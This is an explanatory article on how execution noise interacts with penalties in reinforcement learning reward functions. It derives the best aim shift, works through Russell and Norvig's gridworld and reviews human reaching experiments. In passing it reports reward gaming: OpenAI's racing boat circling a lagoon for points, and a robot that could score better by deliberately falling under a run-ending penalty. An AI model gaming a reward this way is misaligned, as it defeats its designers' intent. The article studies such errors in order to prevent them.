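# Penalties in reward functions when an agent's actions are noisy

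## What are penalty regions and execution noise, and how can a penalty be misspecified?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each step and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Designers commonly attach a negative number to outcomes they want the agent to avoid, such as a collision or a fall. How well that works depends on the size of the number, where it applies, and how precisely the agent can carry out its own choices, which no physical machine does perfectly.

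Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a terrace with a drop along one side. The short route follows the edge and takes 20 seconds, while a route farther from the edge takes 25. At one point on the short route, a pillar forces the robot to aim for a line 10 centimetres from the edge. Its steering is imprecise, so it misses that line by a random amount to either side, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The designer subtracts 1 point for every second of the trip and 100 points if the robot goes over the edge. After a fall, someone puts the robot back and the trip continues.

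The reward function is the designer's scoring rule, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one trip. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a trip could turn out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy, τ is one trip and G(τ) is its return. In utility theory this is called expected utility, and in control theory the aim is to minimise a cost, which is the return with its sign reversed. Many learning methods also discount, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1.

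The space beyond the edge is the penalty region, the set of states or outcomes where the reward function gives a negative reward of size L (here 100). The scatter in the steering is execution noise, the random difference between the action the agent chooses and the action that takes effect. Its standard deviation is σ.

If the steering error follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 10 centimetres towards the drop with a probability of 2.3 per cent. The short route then has an expected return of −20 − 0.023 × 100, or about −22.3, against −25 for the inner route. The best policy therefore takes the short route and falls about once in 44 trips. This is the right policy if the designer thinks a fall is about as bad as 100 seconds of delay. But if the designer chose 100 to mean that the robot should never fall, the penalty is too small, and more training will not fix that.

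### Execution noise and other kinds of randomness

Two models of execution noise are common. In one, the agent chooses an action a, but the action that takes effect is a + ε, where the error ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Research on human movement uses this model. *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, for example, treats the endpoint of a movement as normally distributed around the aim point, which is where the movement would end without noise. For the robot at the pillar, the aim point is the line 10 centimetres from the edge.

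The other model suits agents that pick from a short list of moves. With probability q, another action replaces the chosen one. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid with lava, where a random move overrode the agent's choice with probability 0.25. The random move sometimes matches the chosen one, so the share of steps that go wrong is lower than q (19 per cent, if there are four equally likely moves). The noise can be much heavier. In the optional slippery version of Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a standard practice task, the agent is equally likely to move in the intended direction or in either of the two directions at right angles to it, according to EnvPool's *toy text* documentation.

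Some work assumes that an opponent, rather than chance, picks the substitute action. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), Liu, Liu and colleagues assume that the substitute is the worst action available. They took the idea from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), which also has a version that perturbs the action itself. Most of the examples Liu and colleagues give are accidental faults, such as noisy or failing motors, or a patient forgetting a dose. But an opponent who took over the steering at the pillar would send the robot off the edge every time, so a policy built for the worst case keeps further from the edge than random error calls for.

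Unlike execution noise, sensor noise corrupts what the agent observes. The robot misjudges where it is and may choose the wrong action, which it then carries out exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) tested agents by adding random error to their observations, and two of the stronger agents dropped to 28 and 30 per cent of their noise-free performance. Better sensors would help with this kind of noise, but would do little for a robot that knows its position and cannot stay on its intended path.

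If the noise in each step's reward has mean zero, every policy's expected return stays the same, and so does the best policy, although the agent may need longer to find it. Execution noise, however, can change the ranking of policies because it changes which outcomes happen.

Exploration is the easiest to confuse with execution noise, because researchers often call it "action noise" too. During training, the agent varies its actions on purpose to find out what they lead to. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends reducing this variation as training proceeds, and a designer can switch it off once the agent is in use, which isn't possible with execution noise from a cause like worn steering. Exploration can effectively become execution noise in one of the small test worlds that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent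 can pick up a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to a coin worth 50, but the flask raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves from then on are random whatever it has learned.

### Four ways a penalty can be wrong

A penalty is misspecified if it makes the best policy differ from the one the designer intended. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) formally define misspecification for reward functions in general. They describe what the designer wants as a list of expectations, each limiting how often the agent should be in some set of states. The designer picks a reward function whose resulting policies would meet every expectation if the agent worked as the designer believes it does. The reward function is misspecified if at least one best policy for the actual agent breaks an expectation.

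If execution error is normally distributed, every aim point carries some chance of a fall, however small. A designer who expects deliveries with no falls will therefore find every reward function misspecified, and has to set a tolerable rate of falls instead.

The most obvious way to misspecify a penalty is to get its size wrong. On the terrace, the short route saves 5 points but carries a 2.3 per cent risk, so the inner route has the higher expected reward only if L exceeds about 220. A penalty can also be too large. In the lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, large penalties made the agent take longer to settle on a policy.

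The boundary of a penalty region can also be in the wrong place. Suppose the paving is loose for the last 15 centimetres before the drop and the designer wants the robot to stay off it, but the penalty starts at the edge. A violation is entry into a region the designer wanted the agent to avoid, whether or not the reward function penalises it. By this definition, the robot on the short route commits a violation on about 84 per cent of its trips, and nearly all of these violations incur no penalty.

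Penalties also differ in when they apply, how often, and what happens afterwards. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists two common variants, one that subtracts a constant from the reward at each violation and one that replaces the reward with the penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an unsafe state traps the agent and penalizes it by C at every step from then on. With a discount factor γ, these penalties add up to C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a penalty of 100 per step totals 10,000.

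A penalty that ends the run has the opposite effect, because ending the run also prevents any further point losses. If a fall ended the robot's trip and deducted only 5 points, driving off the edge on purpose halfway along the short route would score −15, which is better than the −20 for arriving.

Lastly, the designer may have assumed the wrong amount of noise. A designer who believes that σ is 10 centimetres will calculate a 16 per cent chance of a fall at the pillar, an expected loss of 16 points, and conclude that a penalty of 100 is enough to keep the robot on the inner route. With the true σ of 5 centimetres, the robot takes the short route. It risks a fall because it steers well enough to make the short route worthwhile, whereas a less accurate robot would have avoided it. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may also ignore the probabilities and reason as if each action had one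 certain result. A designer who reasons this way expects no falls on either route, so any penalty looks adequate.

This list overlaps with the one in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which sorts faulty reward functions into misweighting (the right concerns in the wrong proportions), ontological errors (a different measure standing in for the same concern) and errors of scope. A city makes an error of scope if it monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. An error in the size of a penalty is a misweighting, and many boundary errors are errors of scope. A wrong noise level doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories, because they describe differences between the written reward function and the true one, and this mistake is about the machine.

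### Three causes of the same bad behaviour

An observer cannot tell why a robot keeps falling just by watching it fall. The robot may have a bad reward function. It may also have a good one but have failed to learn the best policy for it, or have learned that policy under noise that differs from the noise it now encounters.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, shows how alike the first two can look. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, with a goal worth 10 points in the opposite corner. Two pits normally carry a 10-point penalty and end the episode. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, the agent went into a pit in all ten training runs. It kept ending episodes in the nearby pit before it had learned what the goal was worth. Jueng at first blamed the reward, but an exact calculation of the best policy gave 6.38 for going to the goal and only about 4.0 for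 the pit. At a pit reward of +20, the agent behaved the same way, but the pit was now worth 16.86, so it had correctly found the best policy for a bad reward function. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of about 7.77. Jueng's grid has no execution noise and the edited pits give rewards instead of penalties, but comparing the agent's behaviour with the exact best policy also works for penalties.

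Published work often doesn't report enough to show whether a penalty is misspecified. Knox and colleagues, who propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, examined eight papers on self-driving cars whose rewards included hints about how to drive. Only three reported the return of the learned policies. Without it, a reader can hardly tell whether frequent collisions came from poor optimisation or from the reward function. Knox and colleagues also discuss a car that never moves. It may have correctly learned that, at its present skill, driving earns less reward than standing still, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve. This behaviour can look like the result of an oversized penalty.

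The third cause can arise even when the reward function and the learning are both sound. A robot trained in a simulator with a σ of 5 centimetres rightly takes the short route. On a machine with worn steering and a σ of 10 centimetres, the same policy falls on 16 per cent of its trips, although the best policy for that machine under the same reward function is the inner route. This mismatch between training and deployment noise is separate from a designer's wrong belief about σ, which can lead to a penalty suited to a different machine even if the agent trains under exactly the noise it will meet. The two problems often occur together because the person who sets the penalty may also set the noise in the simulator.

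Leike and colleagues make a related distinction between specification and robustness problems. Each of their test worlds has a second score, hidden from the agent, that records what the designers really want. They call a problem one of specification when the hidden score and the reward function differ, and one of robustness when the two agree but the agent still does badly. In one of their robustness problems, the boundary of a lava lake moves by one cell between training and testing.

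Two comparisons can help identify why a trained policy falls too often, at least in tasks small enough to calculate the best policy. The first is with the best policy for the written reward function under the noise in use. If that policy also falls too often, the problem is in the reward function. If it does not, the second comparison is between the trained policy and the best policy under the training noise. A difference suggests a problem with the learner, while agreement suggests that the noise has changed. More than one cause can be present at once.

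A count of falls is weak evidence by itself, because noise makes a task harder even for an agent that trained with it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) retrained a simulated running robot at several levels of execution noise. Average falls rose from 164 without noise to 388 at a standard deviation of 0.10. A mismatch between training and use cannot explain this increase, though its size is uncertain because the spread across the ten runs was very wide (211 and 329, respectively).

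Identifying the cause matters because designers tend to edit the reward function first, and that is the right remedy for only one of the three causes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the usual routine, in which designers write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, and edit the reward function by hand.

### Where the subject comes from

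Penalties under execution noise have no single founding paper. The subject draws on three literatures that seldom cite one another's results.

Researchers in reward design study whether a reward function expresses what its designer wanted. The best-known example is the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat outscored human players without finishing the course by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, behavior that had little to do with execution noise.

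Most of the mathematics on how large a penalty has to be comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must avoid certain states. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), for instance, relates the necessary size to the discount rate and the time an agent takes to reach failure.

The third source is decision theory applied to human movement, which focuses on noise. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* describes an early experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, in which people had to quickly touch a screen showing a green circle that earned money, partly overlapped by a red circle that cost money. The best place to aim depends on how much a person's movements vary. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* makes the same point about football: an experienced player can aim a penalty kick close to the post, while a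 less accurate player does better to aim further inside.

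## How does execution noise move the best action away from a penalty?

An agent whose actions are noisy does best to aim some distance away from a penalty. With one target and one penalty, a short formula gives this distance, called the aim shift.

Take a target on a line, running from −w to w. The agent aims at a and lands at x = a + ε, where ε is normally distributed execution noise with standard deviation σ. Landing inside the target pays 1. Landing beyond the right edge costs L, and landing beyond the left edge pays nothing. The expected reward is the probability of a hit minus L times the probability of landing too far right:

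G(a) = P(−w ≤ x ≤ w) − L · P(x > w)

Tanae, Ota and Takiyama (2021), in *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, set up the same calculation for any scoring rule. They multiply the score at each possible landing point by the probability density there, integrate over all landing points, and look for the aim point with the highest result.

### The formula for the best aim

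Suppose the agent moves its aim a tiny step to the left. Some attempts that would have landed just past the right edge now hit the target. Each of these gains 1 + L, because the agent earns the reward and also avoids the penalty. Some attempts that would have landed just inside the left edge now miss, and each of these loses 1. At the best aim point the gains and losses balance. If p(x) is the probability density of landing at x, setting the derivative of G to zero gives

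(1 + L) · p(w) = p(−w)

The normal density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − a)²/2σ²). Dividing both sides by p(w) and taking logarithms gives

ln(1 + L) = [(w − a)² − (w + a)²] / (2σ²) = −2wa/σ²

and solving for a gives the best aim point:

a* = −σ² ln(1 + L) / (2w)

This is the only solution, and it is a maximum, because the expected reward rises as the aim point moves toward it from either side. If the reward for a hit is r instead of 1, L/r replaces L, so only the ratio of penalty to reward matters.

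The table shows the result for a target with w = 1. Violations are landings beyond the right edge.

| σ | L | Best aim | Violations | Hits | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.22 | 0.7% | 93% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 100 | −0.58 | 0.08% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 68% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.90 | 2.9% | 51% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100 | −2.31 | 0.05% | 9.5% | 0.05 |

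The shift grows with the square of the noise σ but only with the logarithm of the penalty L. Doubling σ makes the shift four times as large, whereas doubling the shift by changing only the penalty would require raising L from 100 to 10,200. A designer can therefore predict the aim fairly well even when unsure of the right penalty to within a factor of two, but the same uncertainty about σ makes the prediction nearly useless.

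In the last row the best aim is outside the target. The agent aims more than one unit to the left of the left edge and scores only when a large error carries it back to the right. Its expected reward of 0.05 is the best it can do, since aiming at the centre would give about −15, but an observer would probably conclude that it had never learned where the target was. The best aim is outside the target whenever σ² ln(1 + L) exceeds 2w², which at L = 100 happens once σ passes about 0.66.

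More noise can lead to fewer violations. At L = 100, the agent with σ = 1 violates less often than the one with σ = 0.5 because it aims much farther away. The robot on the terrace showed the same pattern, but here it reverses at lower noise. With σ = 0.25 and L = 100, the best aim is only 0.14 left of centre, the agent hits almost every time, and about 2 attempts in a million end in a violation. Precision this high gives the designer both more hits and fewer violations, whereas a larger penalty reduces violations by giving up some hits.

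An aiming error lowers the expected reward more on one side of the best aim point than on the other. With σ = 0.5 and L = 100, aiming 0.3 too far left lowers it by 0.13, while aiming 0.3 too far right lowers it by 0.33.

### A boundary in the wrong place

The formula assumes that the penalty starts exactly at the edge of the target. Suppose the designer sets L = 5 with σ = 0.5, but by mistake the penalty begins 0.5 farther out, at 1.5. Landings between 1 and 1.5 now pay nothing and cost nothing. The balance at the best aim point becomes

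p(−1) = p(1) + 5 · p(1.5)

Solving this numerically gives a shift of about 0.04, compared with 0.22 for the correct boundary. The agent crosses the real edge on 1.9 per cent of attempts, up from 0.7 per cent, and only about one in eighteen of those crossings is penalised. The penalty has lost most of its effect because few errors reach 1.5.

A larger penalty can make up for a misplaced boundary, but only at one level of noise. With σ = 0.5, raising L from 5 to about 95 brings the shift back to 0.22. If σ then falls to 0.25, the correct boundary with L = 5 gives a shift of 0.056, while the misplaced one with L = 95 gives almost none. If σ rises to 1, the misplaced boundary gives a shift of 1.59 instead of the correct 0.90. A designer who tunes the penalty until the behaviour looks correct may therefore hide a boundary error until the noise changes.

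The opposite mistake is to start the penalty too early. If the penalty of 5 starts at 0.5 instead of 1 and replaces the reward from there on, the effective target runs from −1 to 0.5. The best aim then moves to −0.55, almost as far as a penalty of 100 would move it if the boundary were correct, and the share of attempts that land in the real target falls to 82 per cent.

### Why the penalty has to be one-sided

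The aim moves only because a miss on the right costs more than a miss on the left. If both sides carry the same penalty, the factor 1 + L appears on both sides of the balance and cancels out, so the best aim is the centre at any L. With a penalty of L₁ on the right and L₂ on the left, the formula becomes

a* = −σ² / (2w) · ln[(1 + L₁) / (1 + L₂)]

When σ = 0.5, a penalty of 100 on the right and 5 on the left shifts the best action by 0.35. A single penalty on the right would shift it by less than that if the penalty were 5, and by more if it were 100.

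Raising two equal penalties by the same amount doesn't change where the agent aims or reduce violations, but it can still affect whether the agent tries. With σ = 0.5, an attempt at the centre lands outside the target 4.6 per cent of the time, so its expected reward turns negative once L exceeds about 21. An agent that can stand still for a reward of zero would then do so.

A reward function can also penalise errors on one side without using negative numbers. Tanae and colleagues asked people to reach quickly towards a line 30 centimetres away. The score increased as the movement ended closer to the line, but crossing it scored nothing. Losing the score works like a penalty, so the best aim is again short of the line.

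The square law does not hold for this task, however. In the simple case where the score is proportional to the distance reached, the best aim is 3.1 centimetres short of the line when σ is 1.5 centimetres, and 5.1 centimetres short when σ is 3 centimetres. Doubling the noise therefore increases the shift by only about two thirds. The shift grows more slowly because every centimetre the agent backs away lowers the score a little, whereas in the original problem backing away lowers the score only when an attempt drops off the left edge.

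In two dimensions, researchers generally have to find the best aim point numerically. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, Dekker and Nardini (2015) used each person's scatter to calculate the expected score for aiming at each point on a screen where a penalty circle overlapped a target circle. They then compared the best point with where the person aimed. If researchers know σ, they can also use the one-dimensional formula to estimate L from an observed shift.

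### Errors that don't follow a bell curve

The logarithm in the formula comes from the normal distribution, whose density falls off quickly but never reaches zero. Errors with a different distribution but the same standard deviation can lead to very different behaviour.

Suppose the error is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives it a standard deviation of 1. As long as some landings fall beyond the right edge, a small step left gains 1 + L about as often as it loses 1, so the agent should keep moving left until no error can carry it past that edge. The best aim is therefore −0.73 for any positive L. With that aim, the agent hits the target 58 per cent of the time and never incurs the penalty.

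The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal distribution and produces more very large errors. For moderate penalties, the best aim is again shifted left by an amount proportional to ln(1 + L), but the shift grows with σ rather than σ². Once the aim is left of the target, moving it further left reduces the chances of landing at the two edges by the same factor. So with σ = 1 and w = 1, no aim point has a positive expected reward once L exceeds about 16.

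At σ = 1 and L = 100, the agent with uniform error hits more than half the time, the one with normal error hits less than a tenth of the time, and the one with Laplace error does best by not trying. A designer who knows only σ cannot tell which result to expect. Rare, large errors matter most when the penalty is large, and they are the hardest to measure because a short test may not contain any.

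### Many steps: walking into a wall on purpose

In most reinforcement learning tasks, the agent acts many times and can recover from an error. The standard example is a small grid in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right square gives a reward of +1, the square directly below it gives −1, and entering either one ends the run. Every move gives a small negative reward, normally −0.04.

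Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side, at right angles, with probability 0.1. An agent that runs into a wall or the outer edge stays where it is. Without slips, the agent could reach the goal by going up twice and then right three times, but with slips this fixed sequence reaches it only about a third of the time. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) explains that the agent needs an action for every square it might end up in.

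In the square between the wall and the −1, going up leads towards the goal, but the agent has a 10 per cent chance of slipping to the right, into the −1. If it goes left, into the wall, it stays put 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips up or down, so it cannot land in the −1. When the penalty for each move is small enough, the best policy is to keep pushing against the wall until a slip moves the agent away.

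The exercise on this grid in *Making Complex Decisions*, the textbook chapter that introduces it, comes with a useful hint: the value of any fixed policy changes linearly with the cost of a move. That is because its value is the expected final reward minus the expected number of moves times the cost c. An agent that goes up from the square beside the −1 reaches the goal 87.7 per cent of the time and needs 2.3 moves on average, counting both good and bad endings. Its value from that square is

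0.753 − 2.33c

An agent that pushes against the wall always reaches the goal in the end. It needs 5 moves on average to slip free, and half the time it slips downwards and has to go the long way round, so the average is 11.3 moves in all. Its value is

1 − 11.34c

The two are equal at c = 0.0274. Removing a 12.3 per cent risk of the −1 is worth nine extra moves only when c is below that value. At the usual c of 0.04, the agent goes up, but the choice is fairly close. Hahsler, in *MDP*, calculates a value of 0.700 for going up and 0.681 for moving into the wall once and then acting optimally.

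A similar strategy works in the corner square below the −1. The agent can push down against the outer edge, staying put 90 per cent of the time, until it slips left. This takes 10 moves on average and stops being worthwhile at a lower per-move penalty, 0.0221.

### Where the best policy changes

The best policy changes at eight values of the cost per move. The published solutions to the textbook's third edition, in *Making Complex Decisions*, give all eight, with a warning that the calculation is numerically unstable because the lines for neighbouring policies are nearly parallel. Solving the equations exactly confirms two of the published values to four decimal places and corrects the other six. The table gives the published and exact values, along with the share of runs from the start that end in the −1 once the cost passes each value.

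| Cost per move (exact) | Published value | What changes in the best policy | Runs ending in the −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Agent pushes against a wall on both squares next to the −1 | 0% |
| 0.0221 | 0.0218 | Below the −1: goes left instead of into the outer edge | 0% |
| 0.0274 | 0.0274 | Left of the −1: goes up instead of into the wall | 1.4% |
| 0.0448 | 0.0480 | Third square of the bottom row: goes up instead of left | 1.4% |
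| 0.0850 | 0.0850 | Second square of the bottom row: goes right instead of left | 2.7% |
| 0.4526 | 0.4278 | Below the −1: goes straight into it | 3.6% |
| 0.7311 | 0.7083 | Start: goes right instead of up | 19% |
| 1.5643 | 1.3702 | Third square of the bottom row: goes right, towards the −1 | 79% |
| 1.6497 | 1.6284 | Left of the −1: goes straight into it | 89% |

Gao in effect applies the penalty for each move to the final move too, while Hahsler doesn't. For any policy that eventually ends the run, this difference changes the value from every square by the same amount, so the thresholds are the same.

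The shares in the last column rise unevenly. As the cost increases more than twentyfold, from 0.03 to 0.7, they go from 1.4 to only 3.6 per cent. When the cost passes 0.7311, the agent starts taking the route beside the −1, and the share jumps to 19 per cent. That route is no longer than the other one, but a slip on it may end the run early, and each further move now costs so much that an early end is worth some risk. At the highest costs, the agent heads for the −1 because it is the nearest exit. Gao's diagram for costs above 1.6284 shows the agent beside the −1 heading for the +1, which is correct only up to 1.6497.

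A designer who raises the cost per move, perhaps to make the agent hurry, but keeps the penalty fixed has in effect lowered the penalty. At the usual cost of 0.04, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 makes the agent push against the wall again and removes all violations (the exact threshold is 1.92). A finite penalty can do this here because the agent only slips sideways, so it can choose a direction in which no slip reaches the penalised square. With normally distributed error, no finite penalty could remove all violations.

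Another example in the chapter's solutions uses a three-by-three grid with the same slips. The top right square gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, the top left square carries an adjustable penalty, and every other square gives a reward of −1. When the penalty is 3, an agent directly below the penalised square goes right, towards the goal, despite a 10 per cent chance of slipping up into the penalised square. When the penalty is 100, the agent first goes down, away from the goal, because a downward move can only slip sideways, not up into the penalised square.

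Less noise can also make an agent stop avoiding a penalty. If the slip rate in Russell and Norvig's grid falls from 20 to 10 per cent, pushing against the wall is the best action only if each move subtracts less than about 0.0083 from the total reward. Going up becomes safer, with the risk of ending in the −1 falling from 12.3 to 5.5 per cent. Pushing against the wall becomes slower, because the agent needs a slip to get free, which now takes 10 moves on average instead of 5. If each move subtracts 0.02, the agent sometimes enters the −1 at the 10 per cent slip rate but never does at 20 per cent.

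## Do people shift their aim as the theory predicts?

People shift their aim away from a penalty, and in simple layouts they shift it by nearly the best amount. With other payoffs, many aim too near the penalty or too far from it, and they hardly improve over thousands of attempts. Human movement is a good test of the theory because experimenters can measure each person's scatter, pay by a known rule and calculate the best aim for that person.

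### Touching a target next to a penalty

In the basic task, which Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy published in 2003, people reach for a target circle that overlaps a penalty circle on a touch screen. The deadline is too short for them to correct the movement on the way. In a later version, reported in *Sensori-motor choices based on a rapid judgment of expected gain* (Trommershäuser, Landy and Maloney, 2006), six people had 700 milliseconds to respond. Touching the penalty circle lost them 0, 100 or 500 points, and 1,000 points were worth 10 cents. They aimed further from the centre of the target when the penalty was larger and when its circle was closer, as the theory predicts.

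Adults also shifted their aim by about the amount the theory predicts. In the 2003 experiments they aimed close to the point that would have earned them the most, and Dekker and Nardini found the same in 15 adults with a child-friendly version of the task. In that version, hitting the target earned 1 point, hitting the penalty circle lost 1 or 5, and responding too slowly lost 7. Dekker and Nardini also tested 48 children aged 6 to 11, who aimed too close to the penalty circle and lost points as a result.

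Adults also seem to know what score they can expect from a layout before they move. When the six people in the 2006 study had to choose between two layouts, they tended to prefer the one with the higher expected score given their own scatter, whether they chose by touching it or by pressing a key.

People who aim well at one level of noise could be following a rule of thumb, such as touching the middle of the part of the target outside the penalty area. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the noise. In *Optimal Compensation for Changes in Task-Relevant Movement Variability* (2005), Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues did this by altering where people saw their fingertip land, and people adjusted their aim appropriately.

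Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010), in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, added only horizontal noise to people's reaches. On some trials, the image on the screen began to drift left or right halfway through the reach. Such a drift pulls the hand along by reflex, too late for the person to correct. For eight of the nine people, the horizontal variance of the landing points rose to between 2.5 and 3.8 times its former value, while the vertical variance changed little. The drift did not affect the ninth person's reaches, and that person's aim stayed the same.

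The eight people moved their aim further from the penalty, as they should. But with horizontal noise, the best response is to keep a larger distance from a penalty at the side than from one above or below, and they kept about the same distance from both. They aimed as if the extra scatter were equal in every direction. A model based on that assumption predicted their aim points well (the regression slope was 0.94, where 1 is perfect), while a model based on their true scatter predicted them badly, with a slope of 0.34. Each session had started with reaches without penalties, so people could have seen which way their errors went, but they apparently learned how large the errors were and ignored the direction.

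### Payoffs that people get wrong

With one target and one penalty circle, the best aim lies on the straight line through the two centres, and the person only has to judge how far along it to aim. Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues (2004) added a second penalty circle in *Planning Rapid Movements to Maximize Gain in Scenes with Multiple Regions*, so people also had to judge the direction. Hitting the target earned 40 points, hitting one penalty circle lost 50, and hitting the other lost 10 or 20, depending on the session. Five of the six people earned about as much as the best aim would have earned them, but their aim points were slightly off, in one session possibly towards the circle with the larger penalty.

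People can aim at the wrong point and still earn well because the expected score changes little near the best aim point. Chance also strongly affects earnings, which ranged across people and sessions from 72 to 121 per cent of what the best aim would earn on average. Earnings near 100 per cent are therefore weaker evidence of a correct aim than they seem.

A 2006 study by Wu's group, which compared symmetric and asymmetric layouts, found a clearer failure. According to Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, people aimed well when the best aim point was inside the target, but the same people aimed badly when it was inside a penalty region. The best aim point can be inside a penalty region when one penalty is heavy and the other light, because hitting the light one often is then better than risking the heavy one.

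Ota and colleagues tested how long such errors last. Fifteen people pressed a button after a signal. The longer they waited, the more they scored, up to 100 points at 2.3 seconds, but any later press scored zero and set off an unpleasant alarm and a flashing red lamp. Each person did 250 trials a day for nine days. After every trial they learned how early or late they had been, their score for that trial and their total so far.

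In one example that Ota and colleagues plot, a person's response times have a standard deviation of 202 milliseconds. That person gets the highest expected score by aiming about 356 milliseconds early, which makes about 4 per cent of presses too late. With a standard deviation of 83 milliseconds, the best aim is only about 180 milliseconds early.

Practice made people's timing steadier, mostly in the first few days, and their scores went up. Their aim improved after the first day and then stopped improving. On the last day, ten of the fifteen people still aimed suboptimally. Some were risk-seeking, which in this research means aiming too near the penalty, and others were risk-averse, which means aiming too far from it.

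People also tended to keep the bias they started with. Regressing each person's bias on day 9 on their bias on day 1 gave a slope of 0.70 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.00). If one person aimed 100 milliseconds later than another on day 1, relative to each person's own best aim, the expected gap on day 9 was about 70 milliseconds.

As a control, the same people did a version in which late presses lost points at the same rate as early ones. They showed no significant bias, averaging 19 milliseconds from the 2.3-second mark on the first day. Ota and colleagues conclude that the asymmetric payoff caused the errors in the main task. However, the best aim in the symmetric version is 2.3 seconds no matter how noisy a person's timing is, so the control shows that people can centre their presses on a moment in time but doesn't test whether they can allow for noise.

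Asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the original touch task also has a penalty on only one side, and adults do well at it. One difference is that a touch anywhere in the uncovered part of the target earns the same score, whereas in the button task the score rises until the point where it drops to zero. Four of the fifteen people aimed close to that point regardless of how variable their timing was. Ota and colleagues suggest that these four may have followed a simple rule of aiming near the highest score, which works poorly when that score is next to a drop.

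The bias could also be partly measurement error. Researchers estimate a person's noise from the scatter of the results, but some of that scatter may come from the person trying different aims. The estimate is then too high, the calculated best aim is too far from the penalty, and the person looks more risk-seeking than they are. For this reason, *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* gives a range of best aims instead of a single one. But Tanae and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier work, people's scatter did not differ significantly when they had a fixed target at their own preferred aim point. This error also could not explain why some people aim too cautiously.

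### Why practice does not correct the aim

One explanation is that the value people place on points isn't proportional to the number of points. Ota and colleagues modelled this by raising the points to a power α. If α is 2, for example, 100 points feel four times as good as 50, so it seems worth taking more risk to get the last few. The average α fell from 2.62 on the first day to 1.41 on the last, and the number of people with an α above 1 fell from eleven of the fifteen to seven. An earlier study by O'Brien and Ahmed, which used a similar payoff, also found that people gave too much weight to rewards and too little to penalties.

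Another explanation is that people misjudge their own noise. For someone with a standard deviation of 202 milliseconds, an α of 2.62 moves the preferred aim from 356 to about 267 milliseconds early. Someone who values points correctly but believes their standard deviation is 136 milliseconds would choose the same aim. Ota and colleagues acknowledge that their fit can't separate these causes, because it estimates only one number.

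Evidence from other tasks gives some support to the idea that people misjudge their own noise. People in Hudson and colleagues' experiment misjudged the shape of their scatter, but not its overall size. In studies where people chose between easier and harder targets, most acted as if they were steadier than they were, while some made the opposite error.

Dekker and Nardini tested whether distorted values or distorted probabilities explained why the children aimed too close to the penalty. Their participants marked numbers on a line, chose between losing 5 points once and losing 1 point several times, and estimated how many touches out of ten would land in circles of different sizes. Neither distortion explained the children's aim. The children may have had trouble combining values and probabilities while planning a movement, or may have been choosing by some criterion other than the highest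 score.

However, these tests asked for spoken or written judgements, and the knowledge that guides a movement may be different. *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory*, a review by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008), contrasts people's near-optimal choices in movement tasks with their poor choices in equivalent economic gambles, where they often misrepresent probabilities.

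Some of the apparent caution may be sensible. The calculated best aim in the button task is based only on points, but people also heard the alarm whenever they were late. Someone who particularly disliked the alarm had a good reason to press earlier than the calculated best time.

A third explanation is that the feedback never shows people where to aim. In most studies of motor learning, people can see the target, so after every miss they know how far off they were and in which direction, and they can adapt within about 100 trials. In the button task, people know how early or late they were, but they have to work out from their scores how early to aim.

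Scores are a poor guide to the best aim. If a person's timing has a standard deviation of 202 milliseconds, the best aim earns an average of 80.5 points per trial, and aiming 100 milliseconds later earns only 2.3 points less. But the average of a 50-trial block varies by about 3 or 4 points by chance, mostly because a few late presses score zero. To be reasonably sure which aim is better (a difference of two standard errors), a person would need about sixteen blocks at each, or 1,600 trials in total. They would also have to hold each aim steady throughout, and the best aim would change as their timing improved.

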